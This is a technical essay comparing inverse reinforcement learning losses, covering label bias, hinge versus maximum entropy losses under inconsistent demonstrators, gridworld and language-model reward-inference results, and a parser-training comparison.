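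The reply holds for a known reward, but the learner first has to infer the reward. Suppose the motorway is now the best route, with a return of −1 against −1.2 for each of the others, and the commuter follows the soft model at η = 1. The commuter takes the side street on 62% of days, because it leads to two acceptable routes. A learner that assumes ordinary values concludes that the side street is better than the motorway by 0.49, and will recommend the wrong road every day. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes more generally that the Boltzmann model does not reliably recover the optimal policies of causal entropy demonstrators, because these demonstrators may often take suboptimal actions.

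The opposite mistake is also possible. If the commuter follows the ordinary-value model and takes the motorway on 45% of days, although it is the worst route by 0.2, fitting a maximum entropy model makes it look the best by 0.49. A good fit doesn't show which model is right. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) derives a closed-form reward that reproduces a demonstrator's action probabilities exactly under ordinary values, and causal entropy can do the same under soft values.

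### Whether soft values remove the bias

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) attributes label bias to computing action probabilities locally, in each state, but local probabilities computed from soft values remove the bias in the commuter's case. With zero weights and η = 1, the soft value of the junction is log 2, because two routes lead on from it. The side street is therefore twice as likely as the motorway, and its probability of two thirds is divided equally between the two routes at the junction. The bias arose because an ordinary maximum ignores the number of routes ahead, which a log-sum-exp takes into account.

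*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) checks this on a network with four paths, of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6. Choosing among whole paths gives the path of length 3 a probability of 24.18%. Choosing one road at a time with soft values gives the same probability, 0.3307 × 0.7311, whereas ordinary values would give 19.4%.

The agreement depends on conditions that Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) list in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. These include deterministic transitions, no discounting and certain arrival at the destination. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the junction's soft value counts for less at home, and the motorway's probability is 35% instead of a third.

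Soft values can also reproduce the original 50/25/25 split. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) measures entropy relative to a reference policy, which the agent follows when it has no reason to do otherwise. If the reference policy chooses evenly among the actions in each state, a commuter with zero weights takes the motorway half the time. This is a bias only if an indifferent commuter should choose evenly among routes rather than among roads.

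Some evidence suggests that people do not choose evenly among routes. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed participants equally long paths around an obstacle on a grid. With one path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. With one path on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% of another group still chose the left, whereas a model with exponential probabilities over whole paths predicted 23%. Their model, which gives less weight to paths with similar features, predicted 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, and they picked complete paths rather than deciding at each junction, so the result may not carry over to driving. Transport researchers have long made a similar correction. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) describes path-size logit, which penalises routes that share roads, as arguably the most widely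 used route-choice model.

Ordinary values happen to give a similar correction on the commuter's morning trip, where the two similar routes share their first road. They give no correction on the trip home, where the same routes share their last road, so they can't reliably replace modelling the overlap directly.

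## Whether the hinge loss is a likelihood, and what inconsistent demonstrations show

Bayesian IRL gives every recorded action a probability and combines these probabilities with a prior belief about the reward. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most other IRL methods have the same form. In their framework, a method returns the reward with the highest posterior probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, where

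P(θ|D) ∝ exp(βf(D;θ)) · P(θ).

Here f measures how well the weights θ fit the demonstrations, β sets how much that fit counts, and P(θ) is the prior. Taking logarithms gives βf plus the log prior, so f acts as a negated dissimilarity and the prior as a penalty. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² is equivalent to the usual squared penalty with λ = 1/(βσ²).

| Method | Fit f(D;θ) | Prior |
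|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | θ·Φ_E − max_π θ·Φ_π | Uniform |
| Max-margin planning without its loss function | The same, to the power q = 1 or 2 | Gaussian |
| MWAL | The smallest entry of Φ_θ − Φ_E | Uniform |
| Policy matching | −Σ_s μ_E(s) Σ_a [π_θ − π_E]² | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | log P_θ(D) | Uniform |

The second row omits the bonus for departing from the demonstrations, leaving the perceptron loss with its sign reversed. With a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate is then the zero reward whenever some policy achieves the demonstrator's feature expectations, as with the projection algorithm. The equivalence is correct for q = 1, but it applies to a version of max-margin planning that learns nothing from a perfect demonstrator.

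For q = 2 the formula also has the wrong sign. Squaring f makes it positive, so exp(βf²) is largest for rewards that fit badly. The full proof in Choi and Kim (2015), *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has the same error. A minus sign in front of the square would fix it.

The bonus can be restored by defining f as θ·Φ_E − max_π [θ·Φ_π + cℓ_π]. But any loss J can be written as exp(−βJ), so the form alone doesn't rule out any loss. The Bayesian reading is meaningful only if exp(βf) is a likelihood, meaning the probability of the recorded data under each reward.

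### Dividing by the total

Probabilities have to add up to 1 over everything the demonstrator might have done. Take a single trajectory in a deterministic environment, with q = 1 and β = 1/η. Without the bonus,

exp(βf) = exp([θ·Φ(ξ) − M(θ)]/η), where M(θ) = max_ξ′ θ·Φ(ξ′).

For the commuter with weights (−1, −1) and η = 1, exp(βf) is 1 for the park road and 0.37 for each of the other two routes, a total of 1.74. With zero weights, it is 1 for all three routes, a total of 3. The total depends on the reward, so exp(βf) is not a likelihood. The missing normalisation favours zero weights most, because they give each of three mutually exclusive routes a value of 1, as if each were certain.

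Dividing by the total fixes this. M(θ) is the same for every trajectory, so it cancels, leaving

exp(θ·Φ(ξ)/η) / Σ_ξ′ exp(θ·Φ(ξ′)/η).

This is exactly the maximum entropy model. So for a single deterministic trajectory, the second and last rows of Choi and Kim's table differ only in their priors and in whether they include the division. In a random environment, weighting each trajectory by the probability of its chance events and then dividing gives the 2008 model of Ziebart and colleagues, which assigns too much probability to lucky outcomes.

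Another problem is that the f for max-margin planning uses the average return of the demonstrations, whereas the log-likelihood in the last row is a sum over them. With β fixed, a thousand demonstrations would therefore carry no more weight against the prior than ten.

The bonus complicates the division because it depends on which trajectory was demonstrated. Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and each has a loss of 1 when the commuter took the other. Let g be A's score minus B's. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − g) when the commuter takes A and max(0, 1 + g) when the commuter takes B. With β = 1, the two values of exp(−hinge loss) add up to 0.74 when the routes tie, 1.14 when g = 1, and almost 1 when g is very large.

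*Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines* (Sollich, 2002) works through this problem for ordinary two-way classification. Dividing by the total gives a proper model, in which the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−2g)) for g between −1 and 1. But the total varies with g, so the negative logarithm of this probability is no longer the hinge loss, and the MAP estimate is no longer the support vector machine's solution.

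Sollich's alternative keeps the hinge loss but multiplies both values by a constant so that their total never exceeds 1, and assigns the remaining probability to a "don't know" outcome. To generate data, the model draws a reward from the prior and then draws choices. Whenever it draws "don't know", it discards the reward and all the choices so far and starts again with a new reward. The MAP estimate of this model is exactly the support vector machine's solution.

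The drawback is a prior that depends on the number of recordings. With β = 1, a reward that ties A and B is kept at each trip with probability 0.65, so it is kept through all ten trips only 1.3% of the time. A reward with a gap of exactly 1 is always kept. Recording ten trips therefore lowers the prior odds of a tie, relative to a gap of 1, by a factor of 77, whichever routes the commuter took. The hinge loss can be part of a probability model, but this model seems an odd description of a commuter.

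This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best route, but it does to someone who wants to know how often the commuter will take each route, or to choose the penalty by how probable it makes the data. Sollich ignored normalisation in an earlier attempt but later concluded that choosing the penalty this way requires it.

### Two routes and a divided commuter

Suppose the commuter takes A on 60% of days and B on 40%, for no reason that the features capture. There is no penalty on the weights, and the learner can choose any gap g.

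Under the hinge loss, a small increase in g lowers the loss on each of the 60% of days with A and raises it by the same amount on each of the other 40%. The learner therefore increases g until it reaches 1, where the loss on A's days is zero. The same holds for any majority short of 100%, so a commuter who takes A on 51% of days and one who takes it on 99% produce the same gap.

The perceptron loss is zero when the routes tie, and ranking one route above the other produces a loss on the days when the commuter takes the lower-ranked one. Maximum entropy sets the gap to the log-odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which reproduces the 60% exactly. The table gives the gap for this commuter, for one who splits trips 90/10, and for one who divides them 40/30/30 among three routes. All margins are 1, as is the temperature of the two soft losses.

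| Loss | 60/40 | 90/10 | 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-margin, linear slack | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Max-margin, squared slack | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.405 | 2.197 | 0.288 |
| Softmax-margin | 0.732 | 3.098 | 0.404 |

Zhang, Dai and Jordan (2012), in *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods*, list the corresponding results for two-way classification. If p is the probability of the first class, the logistic loss gives the log-odds, the hinge loss gives only the sign of p − ½, and the squared hinge loss gives 2p − 1. When there are two routes, max-margin planning therefore discards the probability if the slack is linear but retains it if the slack is squared, as it was in the experiments by Ratliff and colleagues. With squared slack, a gap of 0.2 means a probability of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 60%.

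Softmax-margin is easy to misread. Putting its gap of 0.732 into the maximum entropy formula gives A a probability of 67.5%, because the bonus has inflated the lead. The correct formula comes from setting the slope of the softmax-margin loss to zero. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), it is

p = σ(1 + g) / [σ(1 + g) + σ(1 − g)],

which turns 0.732 back into 60%. The two-route softmax-margin loss is the one that Zhang and colleagues call a coherence function, and they recommend it partly because, unlike the hinge loss, it provides a probability estimate. In principle, the same approach works for any number of routes. It needs the softmax-margin probabilities with each route in turn as the demonstration, however, and a real map has far too many routes for that.

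Lower temperatures make the misreading worse. At η = 0.1 the gap is 0.93, and the maximum entropy formula at that temperature would give A a probability of 99.99%. A route planner would still choose correctly, but a traffic forecast based on that probability would be badly wrong.

One can add probabilities to a hinge-trained model afterwards. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Platt, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. The curve assigns the same probabilities to all decisions with the same score gap. If a town has as many 60/40 decisions as 90/10 ones, and the learner can set the score at each freely, every gap is 1 and the fitted curve predicts 75% everywhere. Another method, by Wang and colleagues, trains the model repeatedly with different weights on the two classes and finds the weights at which the prediction changes. For the 60/40 commuter, the predicted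 route changes once B's trips count 1.5 times as much as A's, which implies that the commuter takes A 60% of the time. This works because the hinge loss favours the option with more total weight, but it requires many training runs.

### Three routes without a majority

With a third route, the hinge loss can fail even to identify which route is most popular. Suppose the commuter takes the first route on 40% of days and the other two on 30% each, and every wrong route has a loss of 1. When all three scores tie, the average hinge loss is 1. Raising the first route's score by a small ε lowers the loss by ε on 40% of days but raises it by ε on the other 60%, because the first route is now the strongest competitor on those days. The average loss therefore rises by 0.2ε. Changing the other scores doesn't lower it, and the tie is the unique minimum. Even with unlimited data, the learned scores would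 not show that the commuter prefers the first route.

Statisticians call a loss Fisher consistent if minimising it with unlimited data and unrestricted scores leads to the best prediction. *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (2020) distinguishes consistency for probabilities from the weaker consistency for classification, which requires only the right choice. Maximum entropy is consistent in both senses. The hinge loss with linear slack is consistent only for classification when there are two options, and in general is consistent in neither sense when there are more.

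*On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) cites a 2007 result by Liu that, if every error is equally bad, the multi-way hinge loss is reliable only when one option has a probability of at least one half. The paper extends part of this result, showing that a probability of at least one half is enough for reliability whenever ℓ is a distance, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

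The hinge loss is still an upper bound on the loss of the learned plan, but Nowak-Vila and colleagues warn that this bound is usually very loose. In the 40/30/30 example, the minimum average hinge loss is 1, while always choosing the first route has an average loss of 0.6. Minimising the hinge loss produces a tie, so it does not favour the first route.

Softmax-margin does rank the first route highest, with a lead of 0.404 at η = 1. When all margins are equal, it ranks routes by popularity at every positive temperature. If it gave a less popular route the higher score, swapping the two scores would lower the average loss. But the lead shrinks as the temperature falls, approaching η ln 2 (about 0.07 at η = 0.1), and disappears in the limit. *Multicategory large margin classification methods* reports the corresponding general result for three multi-way hinge losses and their smoothed versions,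 whose minimisers approach those of the hinge losses as the temperature goes to zero.

Mixing the hinge loss with the log loss is another remedy. Shi, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction*, give the log loss a weight α and the hinge loss a weight 1 − α. According to their theorem, the mixture picks the most probable option whenever that option has a probability of at least one half, or when

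α > 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − 2p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. For a 40/30/30 split, this requires α to be above 0.5.

That threshold is too low. Starting from the tie, a small increase ε in the first route's score raises the average hinge loss by 0.2ε and lowers the average log loss by only 0.067ε, so the learner stays at the tie unless α is above 0.75. The proof moves probability from one tied option to another and wrongly assumes that the option losing probability is then the runner-up. In a three-way tie, the runner-up is the third option. Mixing the losses still works, but it needs more weight on the log loss than the theorem suggests.

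Nowak-Vila and colleagues instead change which alternatives the loss compares with the demonstration. The ordinary hinge loss takes a maximum over single routes, which equals the maximum over all probability distributions on routes. Their "restricted max-margin" loss considers only distributions under which the demonstrated route would be a best prediction. In the 40/30/30 example, this gives the first route a lead of 1 and reduces the average loss to 0.6, the lowest error any prediction can achieve. The drawback for planning is that an ordinary search for the best route no longer computes the maximum.

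These results also depend on ℓ. For more than two options, Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the ordinary hinge loss can be consistent only if ℓ is a distance and every three options have a midpoint z, possibly one of the three. The distance between any two of the three must equal the distance from one to z plus the distance from z to the other. Three equally distant routes fail this condition. Three parallel streets meet it if ℓ counts how many streets apart two routes are, because the middle street can serve as z.

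Suppose the commuter uses those streets, in order, on 40%, 30% and 30% of days. The best prediction is now the middle street, which is on average 0.7 streets from the commuter's choice, while the most popular street is 0.9 away. Minimising the hinge loss selects the middle street, with a lead of 1 over each neighbour. A loss that counts streets is therefore the wrong choice for a learner who wants to predict the most popular street.

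All of these examples let the learner choose each score freely, whereas in IRL the routes' scores all depend on the same few weights. Shi and colleagues show that, under weak assumptions about the set of available scoring functions, a loss that is inconsistent with free scores will also fail to find the best function in the set for at least one distribution.

### The gridworld comparison

Choi and Kim tested the methods on square grids where each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into regions and gave each region its own reward weight. The learner received ten trajectories of 50 steps from an expert following an optimal policy. The table gives the value loss (how far the learned policy's return falls short of the expert's under the true reward), averaged over ten training sets.

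| Method | Prior | 24×24 grid, 36 weights | 32×32 grid, 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin planning | Gaussian | 10.74 | 8.87 |
| Maximum entropy | Uniform | 0.33 | 2.91 |
| Policy matching, plain gradient | Uniform | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| Bayesian IRL likelihood | Uniform | 0.13 | 2.17 |
| Maximum entropy | Gaussian | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| Policy matching | Gaussian | 0.17 | 1.21 |
| Bayesian IRL likelihood | Gaussian | 0.16 | 0.87 |

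On the smaller problem, the three likelihoods with the same Gaussian prior score between 0.16 and 0.19, so the choice of likelihood hardly matters. On the larger problem, where the learner has only 500 recorded actions for 1,024 weights, the worst score is about twice the best. The prior helps all three likelihoods there. However, Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the same Gaussian they used as the prior, so the learner had information it would not have in practice.

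Max-margin planning did far worse than any other method in the table, but the inconsistency problem can't explain this, because the expert was optimal. Choi and Kim blame the small training set. All the methods had the same data, so max-margin planning would have to be especially sensitive to small training sets.

Another possible cause is a mismatch in the returns. Choi and Kim define the demonstrated return as a discounted sum over the recorded steps, here 50, and the optimal return as a discounted sum over an infinite horizon. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step collects 39.5 in the first 50 steps and 100 in total. Comparing these two numbers would make the optimal policy appear to visit the expert's favourite region more often than the expert does, so the learner would lower that region's weight. If the experiment used the formula as written,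 the poor result is weak evidence about margins. The description of the experiment also omits the margin scale, which would have a large effect on the result.

Max-margin planning looked much better on the distance between the learned and true weights, scoring 0.85 on the smaller problem against 6.05 for maximum entropy with a uniform prior. Choi and Kim conclude that the methods with the true prior found weights close to the real ones. But the distance may be small only because both sets of weights were small. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1. If 0.1 was the standard deviation, a vector of zeros would be about 0.1√1,024 = 3.2 from the truth on the larger problem, where max-margin planning scored 3.17. The same calculation gives 2.4 for a 24×24 grid with 576 weights, where max-margin planning scored 2.38. The match is poorer with 36 weights, so this is only a suspicion.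 In their 2015 paper, Choi and Kim warn that distances between rewards can be meaningless and report value loss instead.

The clearest result in the 2011 experiment is that the MAP estimate of the reward did better than the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian IRL uses the mean, which averages over all rewards, including those that do not explain the demonstrations. With the same likelihood and Gaussian prior, the mean had a value loss of 2.21 on the smaller problem, compared with 0.16 for the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim illustrate the cause with a five-state chain, where the average reward makes a wrong action optimal even though the prior is centred on the true reward. Part of the gap might also come from the sampling method, which needs many more iterations to converge.

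The 2015 paper comes closer to testing inconsistent demonstrators. One type of simulated expert chose at random among all actions whose value was within ε of the best. Maximum entropy did better than Bayesian IRL with a fixed temperature when ε was small, and worse when ε was large. A version that learned the temperature from the data did best for every ε. When ε was large, all three methods found policies better than the expert's, so fitting a likelihood can recover a good policy from quite noisy demonstrations. Choi and Kim left max-margin planning and the projection algorithm out of the published results because both had performed significantly worse. This is some evidence against max-margin planning, but they gave no numbers, and the reason could be the same as in 2011.

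### When a margin is enough

Despite the examples so far, margins can suit an outdoor robot, which, like a parser, only has to choose one good plan. If its teacher takes the same path at least half the time and ℓ is a distance, the result of Nowak-Vila and colleagues implies that the hinge loss will identify the right path, given enough data and flexible enough scores.

The threshold of one half is harder to meet than it may sound because it applies to whole plans. A commuter who passes 30 two-way forks and makes the usual turn at each 97% of the time, independently, completes the usual route on only 40% of days. If ℓ is 1 for every imperfect route, the guarantee doesn't apply.

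The Hamming loss can solve this problem. Suppose ℓ counts wrong turns and the score is a sum over forks. The best competitor can then be found one fork at a time, so the hinge loss for the route splits into 30 two-way hinge losses. Each is consistent, so a 51% majority at each fork is enough, provided the features let the learner score each fork separately. With three-way forks and a 40/30/30 split, the ties return at every fork. How ℓ divides a plan can therefore matter more than how consistent the demonstrator is over the whole route.

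The Hamming loss can be asymmetric on maps whose routes have different lengths. If the commuter takes the motorway, the park route contains two wrong actions, but if the commuter takes the park route, the motorway contains only one. In that case the loss is not a distance, so the guarantee for majorities does not cover it.

Shi and colleagues mention that margins also give tighter bounds on the error for new data and make it easy to include a task-specific error measure such as the Hamming distance. Softmax-margin can include such a measure too, but because it never reaches zero, it lacks another advantage of the hinge loss that Sollich describes, which is that the solution depends only on the difficult examples.

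Sollich adds that the margin keeps the solution from vanishing at very low temperatures, which suit a demonstrator who always does the same thing.

The hinge loss therefore seems a reasonable choice for a planner with a reliable teacher, mainly because it only requires a search for the best plan. Maximum entropy or softmax-margin is safer when the demonstrator varies among several good options. Squared slack retains the probabilities in a two-way choice, but it produces the same tie as linear slack when the demonstrator splits 40/30/30 among three options.

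### Rewards inferred from language models

Recent work applies both losses to language models to infer the reward a model learned to pursue in training. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues retrained small models to produce less toxic text. For each prompt, they paired an output from the original model with one from the retrained model and treated the second as preferred. They then looked for a reward R that scores the preferred output higher.

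If Δ is the preferred output's lead, the margin loss is max(0, 0.8 − Δ) and the entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−Δ)). These are the hinge and maximum entropy losses for two routes, with a margin of 0.8 and a temperature of 1. The no-majority problem cannot arise because each comparison has only two options.

The table gives results on test pairs for Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable text scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic one. STARC measures the distance between the learned reward and the one used in training, after removing differences in scale and offset, so lower is better. The "failure-aware" versions emphasize pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, by using a larger margin for the hinge loss and a lower temperature or larger weight for the entropy loss.

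| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin, failures found from toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Entropy, failures found from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin, failures found from small leads | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Entropy, failures found from small leads | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

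Of the basic losses, entropy has the better F1 and margin has the better AUC and STARC, but all the differences are small. In both failure-aware versions, entropy is ahead on all three measures. This is modest evidence for the entropy loss, because it comes from one task and one model, and the extra emphasis takes a different form for each loss.

The failure-aware results also show that a reward can classify well without resembling the original. The version that finds failures from small leads has the best F1 but a much worse STARC than the basic losses. According to the paper's text, this version has the lowest STARC error, but in its table the lowest value is 0.628, for the entropy version that uses toxicity labels.

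*IR$^3$* (2026) extends the entropy approach to more than two outputs. It assumes that the retrained model's probability for an output is the original model's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then normalised. Given one output from the retrained model and K from the original, the learner fits R by maximising the probability of picking the retrained model's output. The normaliser and the original model's probabilities cancel in this comparison, so the learner never has to sum over all possible texts. With K = 1, the loss is the same as the entropy loss in *Learning from Failures*.

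With larger K, replacing this log loss with a hinge loss would bring back the tie. Suppose K = 3, and the retrained model is twice as likely as the original to produce one of the four outputs and just as likely as the original to produce each of the other three. That one output then has a 40% chance of being the retrained model's, and the others have 20% each. If no output in any set had more than a 40% chance, a hinge loss with equal margins would be smallest when every output had the same reward, however many samples the learner collected.

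## The parser-training comparison

The broadest comparison of these algorithms also used a language task. In a 2009 paper in *Machine Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári trained a parser with each of the five algorithms in their framework and another with the perceptron, using the same grammar, features and training sentences for all six.

### A parser as a planner

The parser uses a probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of rules for splitting a phrase into two smaller phrases or replacing it with a word. Each rule's score is the logarithm of its probability, and a tree's score is the sum of its rules' scores.

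"She watched birds with binoculars" has two possible trees. In one she is using the binoculars, and in the other the birds have them. The table shows how often each tree uses each rule, with made-up scores. It leaves out the rules for single words, which are the same in both trees.

| Rule | Score | She has them | The birds have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase | 0 | 1 | 1 |
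| Verb phrase → verb + noun phrase | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Verb phrase → verb phrase + prepositional phrase | −1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Noun phrase → noun phrase + prepositional phrase | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Prepositional phrase → preposition + noun phrase | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total score | | −1.6 | −1.3 |

Parsing can be treated as a planning problem in which the states are partly built trees and the rewards are rule scores. The planner starts with a single unexpanded phrase covering the whole sentence, and each action picks an unexpanded phrase, a rule and a place to split. In "she watched birds with binoculars", once the planner has split off "she", it has to divide the remaining verb phrase. Splitting it after "with" is a dead end, because no rule turns "binoculars" alone into a prepositional phrase.

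The parser compares the other two splits by working up from the words, much as a route planner works back from the destination. The best scores are −0.4 for "watched birds" as a verb phrase, 0 for "with binoculars" and −0.9 for "birds with binoculars" as a noun phrase. Splitting after "watched" therefore scores −0.4 − 0.9 = −1.3, and splitting after "birds" scores −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6. The optimal policy splits after "watched", so "with binoculars" describes the birds. There are far too many partial trees to list, but Neu and Szepesvári prove that the advantage of one action over another depends only on the phrase being split. A standard parsing algorithm already computes the required scores.

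If the planner could expand phrases in any order, there would be 640 ways to build the tree where she has the binoculars and 384 ways to build the other. A maximum entropy model that counted each order as a separate trajectory would favour the first reading by 5 to 3 even when both trees had the same score. Neu and Szepesvári, who were concerned about label bias, allow the planner to expand only the leftmost unfinished phrase, so each tree has exactly one trajectory.

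Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2021), in *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing*, point out that a grammar supplies the start state, actions and transitions of an MDP, but not its reward. Neu and Szepesvári's baseline parser bases each rule's reward on how often the rule occurs in a treebank, a collection of hand-parsed sentences. The IRL algorithms treat the same trees as demonstrations and adjust the rewards until the parser reproduces them.

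### Existing parsers under other names

Each reward feature counts the uses of one rule, so the weights θ are the rule scores. Several IRL algorithms are then known ways to train a parser. The perceptron is the method that Collins and Roark applied to parsing in 2004, and MWAL is the same method with multiplicative updates. Max-margin planning has essentially the same objective as *Max-Margin Parsing* (Taskar, Klein and colleagues, 2004), but uses a different optimiser. Maximum entropy is close to the method in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (Charniak and Johnson, 2005). That method lists the 50 best trees for each sentence and learns to choose among them.

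Neu and Szepesvári present policy matching as their new algorithm. For each phrase in the correct tree, it removes everything below that phrase and compares the model's probabilities for the possible splits with the correct split. Projection had not been used to train parsers before either, but policy matching did much better.

The max-margin method builds its margin from rule counts. It lowers each rule's score by c for every time the correct tree uses that rule. Suppose the correct reading is that she has the binoculars, and c = 0.5, the value in the experiments. The correct tree uses four of the rules in the table and loses 2 points. The wrong tree uses three of those four and loses 1.5, so the correct tree must lead by at least 0.5 before these deductions. Taskar and colleagues instead count wrong constituents, which are phrases with the wrong label or extent. That seems a better measure,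 because rule counts don't change when a parser uses the right rules in the wrong places.

The paper has a sign error here. Its pseudocode subtracts c times the rule count from the score, but the accompanying text defines the loss as *minus* c times the count. Subtracting that loss, as the general framework does, would raise the correct tree's score. In the example, the correct tree scores 0.3 below its rival but would gain 0.5 relative to it, so the algorithm would make no update and keep the wrong parse. Neu and Szepesvári presumably ran the version in the pseudocode.

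For this sentence, every method raises the score of the rule that only the correct tree uses and lowers the score of the rule that only the wrong tree uses. The table shows how strongly the additive methods do this at different values of the correct tree's lead. It uses the experiment's settings, including a temperature of 0.1 for policy matching.

| Lead of the correct tree | Perceptron | Max-margin | Maximum entropy | Policy matching |
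|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

At these settings, policy matching is closer to max-margin planning than to maximum entropy. Both make large updates when the trees' scores are nearly tied, and little or no update once the correct tree is well ahead. But policy matching also makes little update on sentences where the correct tree is far behind, which might help if the treebank contains mistakes.

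### The design

Neu and Szepesvári used the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, limited to sentences of up to 15 words. They trained on sections 2 to 21, chose settings on section 22 and tested on section 23. Taskar and colleagues, who used the same split, report 9,753 sentences for training, 603 for development and 421 for testing. The last two counts are probably swapped, because nearly all of Neu and Szepesvári's percentages of perfect test parses correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 603.

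The grammar had 639 nonterminals (types of phrase), compared with 3,975 in the parser of Taskar and colleagues. The algorithms trained 3,392 weights, one for each rule that splits a phrase in two, and left the scores for words fixed. Each phrase label included the label of the phrase above it. Without this, "photos of birds in trees" would have the same rule counts whether the photos or the birds were in the trees, so no choice of weights could separate the two readings.

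Training started from the baseline's scores and ran for 100 passes through the data, with one update per pass. Neu and Szepesvári then kept the weights that did best on the development section. They also rescaled each gradient to a standard length before applying the step size, except in the projection algorithm. The experiment therefore compares how well each method does within 100 steps from a sensible start, which may not be the same as comparing the minima of the losses.

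Maximum entropy should sum over all possible parse trees, but Neu and Szepesvári used only the 50 best under the current weights. A 15-word sentence has about 2.7 million possible binary tree shapes, even before labels. One hundred training passes took about 8 hours for the perceptron and max-margin planning. MWAL and policy matching took 10% longer, and maximum entropy took 13 hours. The whole study used about 30,000 hours of processor time.

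The main measure was F1. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that appear in the correct tree with the same label and extent, and recall is the share of the correct tree's phrases that the parser finds. If P is precision and R is recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the parser wrongly treats the binoculars as belonging to the birds, three of its four multi-word phrases are still correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. A parser that returned only those three phrases would have 100% precision, 75% recall and an F1 of 86%.

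### Results on one test set and on ten

The first two columns below give results on the usual test section after tuning a penalty on the weights. The last two give the average F1 from Neu and Szepesvári's ten-fold cross-validation on sections 2 to 22.

| Method | Test F1 | Perfect parses (%) | Cross-validated F1, no penalty | Cross-validated F1, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.47 | 47.59 | 86.12 | 86.12 |
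| Perceptron | 86.73 | 51.24 | 87.86 | 87.25 |
| MWAL | 87.02 | 52.73 | 87.84 | 86.09 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 55.72 | 88.28 | 88.16 |
| Max-margin | 88.11 | 52.90 | 88.45 | 87.91 |
| Policy matching | 88.58 | 55.80 | 88.26 | 88.46 |

Policy matching has the highest F1 on the test section. It removes 26% of the baseline's error, measured as the gap between the baseline's F1 and 100, while maximum entropy removes 21%. But the two methods get almost the same number of sentences completely right, and max-margin planning gets about 17 fewer than either. In cross-validation without a penalty, policy matching falls to third, and Neu and Szepesvári found no significant difference in F1 among the best three methods. They concluded that the standard practice of testing on a single section can mislead, which may be the paper's most useful result.

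The three methods may still differ by a few tenths of a point. The experiment could easily miss a difference that small, because it had only ten folds and scores varied between them with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.1 points. Neu and Szepesvári report that all three methods significantly outperformed the perceptron and MWAL, although without a penalty they led by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. The perceptron alone achieves about three quarters of the largest gain over the baseline, so learning from parsing errors at all seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

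The penalty improved every method's F1 on the test section. In cross-validation, however, it helped only policy matching and lowered the other four scores, putting MWAL slightly below the baseline. It also made policy matching more stable, reducing the standard deviation of its perfect parses from 5.42 to 2.01 points.

### Step sizes and training data

Max-margin planning was sensitive to the step size. Without a penalty, its test F1 was 88.03 with constant steps but 86.30 when the step size was proportional to 1/k, where k is the pass number. That difference is larger than any gap between the best three methods in the table. Maximum entropy varied much less, from 86.82 to 87.27 across four step-size rules.

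The ranking of the methods also changed with the step-size rule. Maximum entropy ranked first with 1/k, max-margin planning with constant steps, and policy matching with both 1/√k and a rule that adapts the step for each weight. The results with 1/k may have been weak partly because there were few updates. Over 100 steps, the step lengths add up to only about 5 times the first step under 1/k, compared with nearly 19 times under 1/√k.

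The choice of method made more difference with more training data. The table gives test F1 without an added penalty. Every method except projection used step sizes proportional to 1/√k.

| Method | 1 section | 5 sections | 20 sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.22 | 81.56 | 84.47 |
| Projection | 65.80 | 75.07 | 76.81 |
| Perceptron | 69.73 | 82.97 | 86.69 |
| MWAL | 69.80 | 83.00 | 86.54 |
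| Maximum entropy | 70.22 | 83.67 | 87.26 |
| Max-margin | 70.94 | 83.40 | 87.86 |
| Policy matching | 70.67 | 84.02 | 88.03 |

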